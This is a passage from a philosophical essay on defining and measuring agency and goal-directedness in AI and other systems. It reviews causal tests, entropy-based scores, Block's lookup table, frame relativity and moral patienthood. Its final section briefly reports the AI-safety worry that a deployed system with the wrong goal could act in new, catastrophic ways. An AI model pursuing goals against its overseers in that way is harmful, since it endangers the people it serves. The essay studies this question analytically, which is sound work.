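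Their results also show how much the beliefs we attribute to a system depend on the goal. Suppose a system's first move succeeds nine times in ten and takes it to room X, where pressing A would bring a second success. One time in ten the move fails and takes it to room Y, where pressing B would bring a first success. The system can't tell the rooms apart. If it only needs to succeed once, it should press B, which guarantees at least one success, whereas pressing A leaves the chance at 90 per cent.

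If the system simply wants to succeed from now on, then when it presses B it acts as if it were sure of being in room Y. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, though, it should assign a probability of 90 per cent to being in room X. McGregor and colleagues show that we can interpret this behaviour in two ways. We can say that the system updates its beliefs as though it had not yet succeeded, which they call *value-laden filtering*. Or we can say that it follows Bayes' rule and describe its goal differently, so that only the first success counts.

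They suspect that a system's limits might help to single out the better attributions. Limits change which behaviour is optimal. In one version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver must take the second of two identical exits to get home but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never turns off, he misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gets him home one time in four, and without a memory he can't do better. So a random system can also be uniquely optimal, provided we compare it only with systems that have no memory. The theorist then has to decide which limits to attribute to the system, as well as which goal and beliefs.

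### Would it act differently if the world worked differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to make the most profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers cared less about cost.

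Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. One of the outer squares has cheese in it. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it may slide the wrong way. The experimenter can change how slippery the ice is and how often the cheese is on the right. The table gives the mouse's chance of getting the cheese for each choice.

| Chance of going the way it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | If it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
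|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

In the first row, a clockwork mouse that always goes right does as well as a real one, and nobody could tell them apart. If the experimenter changes the ice or the cheese and gives each mouse time to find out, only the real mouse changes its choice.

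The same method can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. Changing how slippery the ice is should then no longer affect the mouse's choice, because the ice mattered only when the mouse's position led to cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn tests of this kind into an algorithm that uses experimental results to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals.

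The algorithm provably gives the right answer under certain assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes. Another is, in effect, that only decisions adapt to changes in their consequences. The proof therefore assumes the claim we wanted to examine, that adapting in this way is what sets agents apart. The algorithm can also go wrong when the assumptions fail. For example, if a person and a robot share a single goal, it labels them as one agent.

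Kenton and colleagues also apply the definition to the thermostat. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees, the room is at 17, and someone has rewired the heater so that it cools the room when it is on. The thermostat switches the heater on, the temperature falls to 16, and the thermostat leaves the heater on. The thermostat will keep cooling the room for as long as the machinery lasts, so it is not an agent.

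But if its designers had known about the heater, they would have built a thermostat that switched on when the room was too warm. The thermostat *together with the process that created it* does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent. They treat programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. A program's responses are usually fixed after training, but the training process would have produced a different program for a different environment. The policy network that chose AlphaGo's moves would therefore not be an agent by itself, although it is easier to describe as one than as a device.

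Two people who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, because one considers the thermostat alone and the other includes its makers. This relativity is mild, since each would accept the other's answer once it was clear which system they were discussing. Kenton and colleagues think the relevant system often includes the process that created the agent, and that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. By the same reasoning, an insect with fixed reflexes might not be an agent, though its lineage, which adapts over many generations, would be.

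The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a fair chance to find out about the change. We can tell a person that the heater now cools, and a mouse can learn about the ice from repeated trials, but it is not obvious how to inform a thermostat. A person in a cold room who had no thermometer and couldn't feel the change would also keep pressing the heater button, and we would attribute this to ignorance.

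A very small change would make the thermostat an agent under this definition. It could check after ten minutes whether the room had become warmer, and reverse its switch if not. It would then adapt to a rewired heater, though it would still have nothing we would want to call a plan. The definition sets no minimum for how many changes like this rewiring a system must be able to cope with.

Kenton and colleagues give two reasons for preferring their definition to the 2018 one. First, the behaviour of a system that makes only one yes-or-no decision is too short for any description to compress it much. Second, a method that considers only what a system actually does may wrongly classify the rock as an agent. The first point is right, but a fair comparison would probably classify the rock correctly, since "it stays where it is" is at least as short as "it wants to block the pipe" and predicts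 just as well.

### How much does a goal improve on guessing?

So far, a system has either counted as an agent or not. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead scores how goal-directed a system is. It uses Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it, and measures how much it helps.

To make a prediction, they need to know what a system with a given goal would do. They don't want to assume that it is perfectly competent, so they consider every level of success that it could have. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. In a grid world, or in any similar problem in which the system can see the current state, this gives the roughly rational agents that Baker and colleagues used, with β measuring consistency. The score of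 a policy π for a goal U is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t}\left(\log\pi_\beta(d_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

Here d<sub>t</sub> is the decision the system makes in situation s<sub>t</sub>, n<sub>t</sub> is the number of options it has, and π<sub>β</sub> is the behaviour of an agent that pursues U with consistency β. The first logarithm is higher when the goal makes the system's decisions more probable. The second subtracts the score from random guessing. MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

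Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, equally often, and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting agent also goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing would give ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal that its decisions can't affect.

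The score compares the goal with guessing instead of with the device description used in 2018, which removes one way for the observer to affect the result. Nozick's Martians could calculate the mouse's movements from physics, but the formula doesn't use that knowledge, so they would get 0.19 as we do. This is very close to Dennett's first reply to Nozick, that how well the intentional stance would work is an objective fact.

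This measure has the same drawback as that reply. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one also gets the maximum score, 0.69 per decision, because the formula ignores the simple rule that predicts its behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and that a system with more options and more decisions can score far higher, but the thermostat still ties with the perfect mouse on a single decision between two options.

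A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues find this reasonable if the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, though they mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score. Armstrong and Mindermann also could not recover the sign of the goal from behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the system toward it. They first varied how often the system acted at random. The best goal they could find scored 26.1 when a tenth of the steps were random, 2.9 when half were, and about 0.1 when nine tenths were. They then had the system behave optimally but made its task easier by enlarging the target. The true goal scored 37.8 with a target of one square and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. An easy goal scores less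 because more kinds of behaviour achieve it, so achieving it is weaker evidence that the system was trying.

They also searched for the best-scoring goal without giving the program the true goal. The scores stayed between 32 and 36 however large the target was. The system always went to the nearest part of the target, so the goal of reaching just those squares fitted its behaviour better than its true goal did. With a target of one square, the search found a goal that scored 34.3, less than the true goal. The search can therefore miss the best goal, so it gives only a lower limit on the best possible score.

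The user's largest remaining choice is which variables the goal may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because we can always say that it wants to do what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out, and warn that scoring a language model by the text it writes would tell us little. If we leave out the variable that the system is actually trying to influence, its score may be misleadingly low. They therefore describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables gives for a goal, and say that a system may be goal-directed even without such evidence.

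Kenton and colleagues face the same difficulty in another form, since they need to know which variables describe the rules of the world, such as the slipperiness of the ice, and which describe single events within it. MacDermott and colleagues show that the causal algorithm classifies the mouse in their example as an agent only if the position of the cheese is labelled as a rule, although the model is essentially the same either way. Their own score doesn't change with the labels, but it does depend on the situations the system happens to meet. Two systems that differ only in their first move may spend their time in different parts of the grid and get very different scores. Testing how the systems respond to changes, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish real goals from accidental ones.

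Later work has tried to separate a system's goal-directedness from its ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a measure published in 2025 accounts for what a system can do, and that language models' goal-directedness, measured this way, is distinct from how well they perform. The paper also reports a 2025 proof that there are strict limits on what we can infer about a system's goals from its behaviour when its model of the world differs from the real world.

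### A machine that looks everything up

We might be able to define agency without an observer by looking at how a system works inside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line. It talks as sensibly as a person, but all it does is search a list. Block concludes that the machine isn't intelligent, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

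We can build the same kind of machine for agency. Suppose a planner works out the best move toward some goal for every possible history of inputs, and someone copies the answers into a table and throws the planner away. With two possible inputs at each step, a table for 100 steps needs more than 10<sup>30</sup> rows. The machine that reads the table never compares two actions or represents a goal, but it behaves exactly like the planner.

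No test of behaviour can tell the table from the planner. The table takes far longer to state than the goal, so the 2018 method would favour "agent" by enormous odds. The measure from MacDermott and colleagues gives the table and the planner the same score, and the table passes Biehl and Virgo's test, as every deterministic machine does. The table can also pass the causal test, which requires a system to adapt. If its inputs include news about the ice and the cheese, it can have a row for each piece of news. Behaviour includes what a system would do in situations that never arise, and a large enough table covers those too.

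Barandiaran and colleagues would exclude the table because it doesn't maintain itself, but they would exclude the planner in its metal box for the same reason. So their definition doesn't explain why the table in particular shouldn't count as an agent.

One answer to Block is that nobody could build such a machine. If a computer with room for a trillion numbers behaves well in 10<sup>30</sup> different situations, it can't be storing the answers separately and must be working them out. So in practice, sufficiently varied behaviour is good evidence about what is inside. But Block's conclusion still holds, because his machine only has to be possible in principle to show that behaving intelligently and being intelligent are different things. A system can also work out answers without having a goal, since a simple rule can generate an enormous number of responses.

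Another answer is that the planning happened earlier and somewhere else. Block credits the intelligence to the programmers. Kenton and colleagues could similarly say that the table and the process that produced it are together an agent, because a different goal would have led to a different table.

If we look inside the machine, it seems better to change one part and see what follows than to read its states as beliefs, which we can do with any deterministic machine. The planner stores its goal in one place, so changing it there redirects the machine's behaviour in every situation, whereas giving the table a new goal requires rewriting a large share of its rows. This difference doesn't depend on what an observer knows or how fast the observer can plan, although someone still has to say what counts as one part.

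Researchers have begun to look for such parts in language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reviews studies that search the models' internal states for structured representations of their environment, and MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their own measure to a network's hidden states. Even if researchers found a map of a maze inside a network, the network might not use it, so they would want to alter the map and see whether the network took a different route. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the opposite view, that goal-directedness depends on the observer.

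Psychologists have long done something like this with animals. Adams changed the value of pressing a lever for his rats, and those with extensive training kept pressing, as if reading from a table. Anyone who thinks the way Block's machine works disqualifies it as an agent should say the same of these rats, at least while they are at the lever, and of a commuter who takes the usual road to work on a day off.

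## Do the choices of boundary and variables make every verdict relative?

Kenton and colleagues had to decide whether to include a thermostat's makers before they could apply their definition to it. Abel and colleagues argue that every verdict about agency depends on choices like this one. They use four conditions, based on those of Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that judging whether a system meets any one of these conditions first requires a choice that the system doesn't determine. They call the four choices together a *reference frame* and conclude that we can measure agency only relative to one.

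### Where does the system end?

Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. Someone holding a stick can use it to act on things and to observe them. Depending on the activity, we could count the stick as part of the person or the surroundings. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that boundaries are hard to draw because agents can extend their thinking into their environment and share agency across social networks.

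Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before they process it. We can count this step as part of the program or as part of the game. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that this choice of boundary can change the value of an action and even the best possible policy, although the program does the same thing either way.

The effect is largest at a boundary that Jiang calls "boundary 0". Computer games get their chance events from a random number generator, which is a deterministic program. Suppose a program guesses heads or tails on a simulated coin toss. If the state of the game leaves out the generator, either guess wins half the time, so both are best moves. If the state includes the generator's contents, one guess is certain to win. The program has no access to those contents, so only about half of the guesses that counted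 as best moves under the first boundary still do under the second.

The program wins half its games in both cases. Jiang points out that the average reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary, because we can measure it by letting the program play.

Some of the other differences are avoidable. In one of Jiang's examples, a program encounters two situations equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. It has only one action and predicts 0.5 in both situations. Every prediction is off by 0.5 if the boundary separates the situations, but exactly right if the boundary merges them into one situation with a random reward. The usual theory therefore guarantees an average reward of at least −0.5 when the situations are separated and at least 0.5 when they are merged. Jiang's revised theory guarantees at least 0.5 with both boundaries, because it uses only the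 program's own predictions and averages over data the program would naturally encounter.

The paper that Abel and colleagues cite for the importance of boundaries also shows how to make them matter less. It doesn't address whether the program is an agent.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may seem different from the other choices, since it determines which system we are asking about. A person with a stick can reach things that the person alone can't, so it isn't surprising if these two systems get different verdicts. They reply that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

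### What is the source of an action?

When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we could call falling something the wall does, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its own movement. Abel and colleagues argue that a causal model can settle such cases only relative to the variables its modeler chose.

They rely here on Kenton and colleagues, who give the example of a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and its readings are either correct or incorrect. The table shows the causal algorithm's results for three modellers who include different variables.

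| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness of the reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correctness of the reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If people measured temperature on a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint, so the algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision. If a modeller leaves out the blueprint, they see only that a different thermometer gets made, and the algorithm labels the thermometer as the decision instead.

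Kenton and colleagues say that these results are consistent and that the labels move predictably. If a modeller leaves out a decision, its label passes to the variables that decision directly affects, and if a modeller leaves out a goal, its label passes to the variables that directly affect that goal. Anyone with the full model can therefore work out what the other two modellers will find.

All three modellers also find an agent. Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that, in some cases, a modeller would find an agent under one plausible choice of variables but not under another. The mouse on the ice is a better example of this, because the causal algorithm finds an agent there only if someone supplies the right labels. But MacDermott and colleagues regard this dependence on labels as a fault in the algorithm.

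### The thermostat that is stuck at 20 degrees

Suppose a thermostat is broken and always outputs "20 degrees". Abel and colleagues point out that we can still say its goal is to set the temperature to 20. We can even say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. Like the reward of zero, such goals fit too easily, so we need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary.

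Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to. We could call a working thermostat adaptive because it changes its output when the room gets colder, or call it a fixed rule because it always responds to the same temperature in the same way. They also cite their own earlier theorem that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour we regard as meaningful.

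Zadeh's remark also suggests a solution, which is to specify what the system adapts to. The working thermostat adapts to the temperature of the room but not to a heater that someone has rewired. Both statements are true whatever anyone means by "adaptive" on its own. Similarly, whether something is poisonous is relative to a species, but nobody chooses the answer. An amount of chocolate that is harmless to a person can poison a dog.

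Abel and colleagues count a system as adaptive if its inputs influence its outputs. The broken thermostat's output never changes, so it isn't adaptive, however we decide which changes are meaningful. It therefore fails one of the four conditions for agency, and it isn't an agent however readily we grant it a goal. To get a different verdict, we would have to redraw the boundary or choose different inputs and outputs.

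*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) includes a check for such cases in its definition. It measures how much a system's available actions can affect what later happens outside it. If a system can choose between two actions that reliably lead to two different outcomes, it scores 1 bit. A system with only one action scores 0, even if it appears active. The paper also warns against mistaking an outside schedule, such as a heater's timer, for a choice. The modeller still has to decide what is outside the system and how far ahead to look, but the broken thermostat scores 0 whenever its single output is its only action.

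### Does it follow that agency is relative?

Abel and colleagues argue that a system with a given boundary is an agent if it meets the other three conditions. They conclude that agency depends on the frame because each condition does. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later.

Their conclusion covers any measurement of agency, but their claims about each condition are narrower. They say that "nearly all" agents have several plausible boundaries, and that for "nearly all" systems the verdict on goals depends on an arbitrary choice. They say the same of the verdict on adaptation for "many" systems, and of the verdict on the source of action only in some cases.

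Even if every condition varied for every system, the overall verdict might not. Suppose that in one frame a system has a goal but doesn't adapt, and in another it adapts but has no goal. Both conditions vary, yet the system isn't an agent in either frame. Its agency varies only if it meets all the conditions in one frame and fails at least one in another.

An answer can also require a frame without depending on which frame we choose. To calculate the distance between two towns from their coordinates, we have to choose where the grid starts and which way it points. That choice changes the coordinates but not the distance.

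Two possible frames need not be equally good. If we drew a boundary through the middle of a thermostat's metal strip, neither a simple rule nor a simple goal would predict much about either half. A badly drawn boundary like this gives us no reason to doubt the thermostat's status. Abel and colleagues refer to "plausible" boundaries, so they must think some frames are better than others. They leave open how to choose among them, but suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle. If that principle selected a single frame, or several that gave the same verdict, little relativity would remain.

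The science writer Philip Ball defends agency as a genuine property of living organisms in *DiFrisco and Gawne response*. He compares it to phase transitions, which are real even though they arise from interactions between molecules. We have to choose large-scale variables such as volume and stiffness to describe water as freezing, but that choice doesn't affect the temperature at which it freezes.

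The comparison works only if people agree on what they are looking for, as they do with ice. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) sorts agency into levels and notes that researchers may differ over which level should be called agency. Discussions of morality and free will usually assume the fourth level. Two researchers could agree about everything a bacterium does and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because each uses the word for a different level. Saying which level they mean would end that disagreement.

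### What do physicists have that we lack?

Velocity, for example, is relative to a frame of reference. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30, the passenger's velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. People don't find this troubling, because there is an exact rule for converting one figure to the other. At everyday speeds, we add or subtract the train's velocity.

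People in both frames also agree on some quantities, such as how fast the passenger is moving past the seats. Near the speed of light the rule for velocities is more complicated, and observers can disagree about both the time Δt and the distance Δx between two events. They still agree on the value of

$$c^2\,\Delta t^2-\Delta x^2$$

where c is the speed of light. Physicists also have a reason to treat these frames as equals, since the laws of physics take the same form in every frame that moves steadily. In a spinning frame, the laws of motion need extra forces, so physicists don't treat every frame alike.

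A similar rule for agency would convert the verdict in one frame into the verdict in another. This is easy for some changes of boundary. Suppose Bohr's stick is rigid, so that each movement of the hand corresponds to exactly one movement of the tip, and vice versa. We can then translate every hypothesis about the hand into a hypothesis about the tip that gives the observed movements the same probability. If the hypotheses also keep their weights, both mixtures in the 2018 calculation stay the same, and so do the odds. If the stick were replaced with a rope, several movements of the hand could produce the same movement of the tip, so some of the evidence would be lost and the odds could change.

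*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) develops more general rules for moving from a detailed causal model to a coarser one. We can make a change in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the change first and make it in the coarse model. The coarse model is valid if both routes give the same result.

They apply this to *actor-critic* programs, which learn from reward and have two parts. The critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor learns to choose the action that the critic rates highest. Neither part has the reward as its goal. The detailed model therefore contains two agents, one whose goal is high ratings and one whose goal is accurate predictions. If we leave out the critic, we get a coarse model with a single agent whose goal is the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this is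 a valid translation of the detailed model, so "two agents" and "one agent" don't conflict, just as the speeds of 1 and 31 metres per second don't.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, moving to a coarser model can't create an agent. One condition is that none of the parts involved changes how it responds when the rest of the model changes. Another is that the translation keeps every difference between the inputs to those parts. When these conditions hold, the coarse model contains no agent in place of those parts, except in the trivial sense that anything is an agent with a constant reward.

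A thermostat shows why the choice of inputs matters. Suppose it heats whenever the room is below 18 degrees, but a coarse model records only whether the room is "cold", meaning below 20. In autumn most cold readings are 19, so the thermostat rarely heats a cold room. In January most are 15, so it nearly always does. In the coarse model, the thermostat appears to change its policy with the season, although its rule stays the same.

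Whether a coarse description in terms of agents works is partly an empirical question. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and its citizens cared about both their own country's pollution and the world's. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. The table compares their average error, summed over the five countries, with the error from assuming that pollution would stay the same.

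| How each country decides | Countries as agents | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Votes with payments that make honesty the best strategy | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The researchers used the same coarse variables each time, but treating countries as agents worked only with the first two voting systems. So the choice of frame doesn't by itself determine the result. The failure with the random system is harder to interpret, because a random choice is hard to predict by any method and the neural network that did the translating may have learned badly.

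*A Matter of Time* (2026) likewise calls for claims about agency that specify a scale and could be refuted by evidence. Its theory concerns living things whose parts decay and regenerate at different speeds. Over a second, a bacterium's membrane can be treated as a fixed container, like a plastic bag. We have to watch for longer to see that the bacterium must keep maintaining it.

These rules are weaker than the physicists' rule for velocities, which converts between frames in both directions, because we usually can't recover a detailed model from a coarse one. Jiang's average reward stays the same when the boundary moves, but it measures how well a system does, and a system can do well by accident. Nobody has yet shown that any measure of agency stays the same across all reasonable frames.

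### One thermostat and two observers

Abel and colleagues describe a different kind of relativity from the one that comes from an observer's knowledge and computing power. The choice of boundary and variables fixes which system and which behaviour are in question, and an observer then compares descriptions of that behaviour. That choice can change while the observer's knowledge and computing power stay the same, and the reverse is also possible.

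Ann and Bert used the same boundary, variables and data, and they agreed on everything a thermostat would do. But they gave opposite verdicts because they had different prior weights.

Now draw the boundary around the thermostat *and* the householder who looks after it. During the winter the heating fails eight times, each time in a new way, and the householder could respond in any of four ways, such as replacing a fuse or lighting a fire. Suppose that the goal of keeping the room warm gives a probability of 80 per cent to what the householder actually does. No rule covers failures that nobody has seen before, so the device description gives only 25 per cent. The eight failures multiply the odds for "agent" by (0.80/0.25)<sup>8</sup>, or about 11,000. If Ann and Bert otherwise lean the same way as before, they reach these verdicts:

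| System | Ann | Bert |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat alone | Agent, 250 to 1 | Device, 250 to 1 |
| Thermostat with householder | Agent, about 2.7 million to 1 | Agent, about 44 to 1 |

Bert's verdict changes with the boundary, although his prior weights and ability to calculate stay the same. Ann and Bert reach different verdicts on the thermostat alone, although they use the same frame.

The two kinds of disagreement also differ in whether naming the system resolves them. If Ann is talking about the thermostat with its householder and Bert about the thermostat alone, they only have to say so. Both can then accept that one system is an agent and the other is a device, just as two people on the phone can agree that it is raining in Leeds and dry in York. If they are both talking about the thermostat alone, naming the system doesn't help, because they already agree on which system they mean.

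Abel and colleagues treat the choice of which goals count as meaningful as part of the frame, along with the boundary, but a preference for short descriptions of goals is also a way of setting an observer's prior. If we judge goals by how useful they are for prediction, we have to ask who is predicting. Ann and Bert could each state their principle and still disagree about the thermostat. They would then have to argue about whose principle is better, and the fact that they hold different principles doesn't show that neither is better.

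## Can moral standing or AI safety rest on a relative verdict?

If Ann calls a thermostat an agent and Bert calls it a device, their disagreement matters little. It would matter more if they were discussing something they might harm or that might harm them. Philosophers appeal to agency when they ask what we owe to other beings, and AI safety researchers do so when they ask what a machine might do. In both cases, it would be awkward if whether something counts as an agent depended on the observer.

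### Would cleverer observers owe us less?

Something is a *moral patient* if it matters morally for its own sake, as a dog does and a doorknob doesn't. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that there is a realistic possibility that a sufficiently rich kind of agency is enough to make something a moral patient, even without consciousness. If agency is also relative to the observer, we get the following argument:

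1. Whether something is a moral patient depends, at least in part, on whether it is an agent.
2. Whether it is an agent depends on what the observer knows and how fast the observer can compute.
3. So whether it is a moral patient also depends, at least in part, on the observer's knowledge and computing power.

Nozick's Martians can predict people's behavior from physics, so to them we would be devices, and agency would not make it wrong for them to take us apart.

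A cleverer observer can also owe more. With the puzzle machine, the observer who was slow at planning favoured "device" and the fast one favoured "agent". Someone who got better at puzzles could therefore acquire new duties to the machine, which is no less strange.

The case for the first premise starts from desires. Suppose a woman wants her house to stay in the family, but her heirs sell it after she dies. Some philosophers think this is bad for her, although she never experiences it. If so, a being that never experiences anything might also be worse off when its desires go unfulfilled. Long and colleagues distinguish three levels of agency that might matter in this way. An intentional agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject these attitudes, and a rational agent can ask whether they are justified and adopt principles. Rational agents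 can make agreements with one another, and under Kant's ethics we must respect them.

Others give agency similar weight. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) treats as live hypotheses some theories, based on agency or desires, under which an AI system could be a moral patient without consciousness. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls's view that a person is anyone with the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They argue that neither capacity requires *sentience*, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. They don't think any current AI system has these capacities, which a person exercises over a whole life. A program that ran for a few minutes could be sentient, but they find it much less clear that it could be a person.

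The argument is valid only if "agent" means the same thing in both premises. Long and colleagues set aside thermostats and simple programs that learn tic-tac-toe. They use *robust agency* to mean the ability to pursue goals through particular cognitive states and processes. The 2018 calculation uses only inputs and outputs, so it would classify a large enough lookup table as an agent even though the table has no such states. This verdict varies with the observer, but that doesn't show that robust agency does too.

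Robust agency could still be relative for another reason. It requires states that represent how things are and how they ought to be, and we can often read the same states in several ways, as with the thermostat that might be detecting burglars. If only usefulness to an interpreter could make one reading correct, robust agency would be relative too. But that is a claim about what makes a state a particular belief or desire, and Orseau and colleagues don't argue for it.

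### Does standing depend on experience instead?

One can also reject the first premise and say that moral standing depends on experience. On that view, a person has moral standing even if a Martian can predict their every scream. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) says that consciousness or sentience may be enough to make something a moral patient. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* reports that most people who write about moral status think it requires consciousness.

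Taking the intentional stance doesn't seem to make people care about a thing. Theriault and Young, in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, point out that we treat a chess computer as though it wants to win, but wouldn't mind turning it into a toaster if we got bored with it. In a 2007 study they describe, Gray and colleagues asked people to compare the minds of babies, robots, dead people, God and others. The answers varied mainly along two dimensions, *Experience* (capacities such as hunger, pain and joy) and *Agency* (capacities such as planning and self-control). Seeing Experience in something was associated with reluctance to harm it, while seeing Agency in it was associated with wanting to punish it for causing harm.

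Later experiments by Sytsma and Machery, which Theriault and Young also review, gave more mixed results. Participants were asked whether lethal experiments would be acceptable. For monkeys, their answers depended on Experience but not on Agency. For a newly discovered alien species, they objected more if the aliens had Agency, and Experience made no difference. When the question was about a single alien, Agency mattered again and Experience had a small effect. People can be wrong about who deserves protection, but these results give the first premise some support in ordinary moral judgment.

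Agency can also affect how we should treat a being that does have experiences. Theriault and Young borrow an example from a Douglas Adams novel, in which a restaurant serves a cow bred to want to be eaten and to say so clearly. The cow's pain matters whether or not the cow is an agent. But whether we should give its request any weight seems to depend on whether we regard the request as a choice or a product of breeding. If agency is relative, two observers could agree that the cow matters and still disagree about whether to do what it asks.

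### Could everyone use the same standard?

Dennett's first reply to Nozick suggests another solution. If moral standing depends on how well the intentional stance *would* predict someone's behavior, a Martian can't escape its duties to that person by using physics to predict the behavior instead.

However, predictive success is a poor measure of how much something matters. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a thermostat that has responded correctly 1,000 times scores 1,000 times as much as a mouse that has run to the cheese once. The score measures evidence for a goal, and that evidence can grow without the thermostat mattering more. To explain why the mouse matters more, we would have to mention something else about it, such as what it can feel or how rich its desires are.

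We could instead use one observer's verdict for everyone. For example, we could count something as an agent if an ordinary adult with ordinary knowledge would predict it best from its goals. A scientist who discovered how an octopus's nerves control its arms would then owe octopuses no less than before. Similarly, the law makes everyone an adult at 18, although people mature at different ages. But a legal age is defensible because it roughly tracks maturity, which doesn't depend on the law. If there is no fact about agency for the standard to track, it is hard to say what would be wrong with a standard chosen by Martians that excluded us.

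John Danaher's *ethical behaviourism*, which Long and colleagues mention, holds that we should treat something as a moral patient if it behaves equivalently to other things that have significant moral status. This test compares one system's behaviour with another's, so it doesn't matter how easily the observer can predict either of them. A Martian would have to treat a person and a robot alike if they behaved the same way. But the test only works if we already accept that some things have moral status, so a Martian who thought neither the person nor the robot mattered couldn't use it to learn that people do.

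Finally, one could accept the conclusion and say that moral standing is relational. The philosopher David Gunkel defends such a view, arguing that a thing's standing depends on how we relate to it and not on properties we must first find inside it. Some duties clearly depend on relationships, since parents owe their children things that strangers don't.

But being able to predict someone isn't a relationship of that kind. A doctor who learns enough about a patient's brain to foresee her next decision doesn't owe her any less. Letting standing depend on the observer's verdict would also excuse too much. In Valladolid in 1550–51, Sepúlveda and Las Casas debated whether the Spanish could rightfully enslave the indigenous people of the Americas. According to Sytsma and Machery, the debate was about whether these people were civilised and rational, not whether they could suffer. If Sepúlveda's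 verdict had determined what he owed them, he would have been right about his own duties. It is much more natural to say he was wrong about *them*. A defender of the relational view can criticise how he related to them, but must base the criticism on something other than Sepúlveda's verdict.

If a desire goes unfulfilled, it makes no difference to the one who has the desire whether somebody could have predicted it from physics. This is a good reason to doubt that the agency that matters morally varies with an observer's computing power. Long and colleagues warn companies against mistaking a mere object for a moral patient, or the reverse. Either mistake is possible only if there is a fact about whether something is a moral patient.

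### Does AI safety need a fact about agency?

In 2021, AI safety researchers discussed what Dennett's account meant for their work. One proposal was to ask how well the intentional stance predicts an AI system's behaviour, instead of whether the system "is" an agent. This question has an answer for any given observer, and answering it doesn't require finding a goal inside the machine.

The main objection was that this leaves a gap in the argument that AI is dangerous. People who make that argument expect a system to do something new once it is in use, perhaps something that kills everyone, and they usually explain this by saying that the system is an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" only means that a goal has predicted the system's behaviour so far, that explanation no longer works. None of the behaviour so far involved human extinction, so we still need a reason to expect the goal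 to predict what the system does next.

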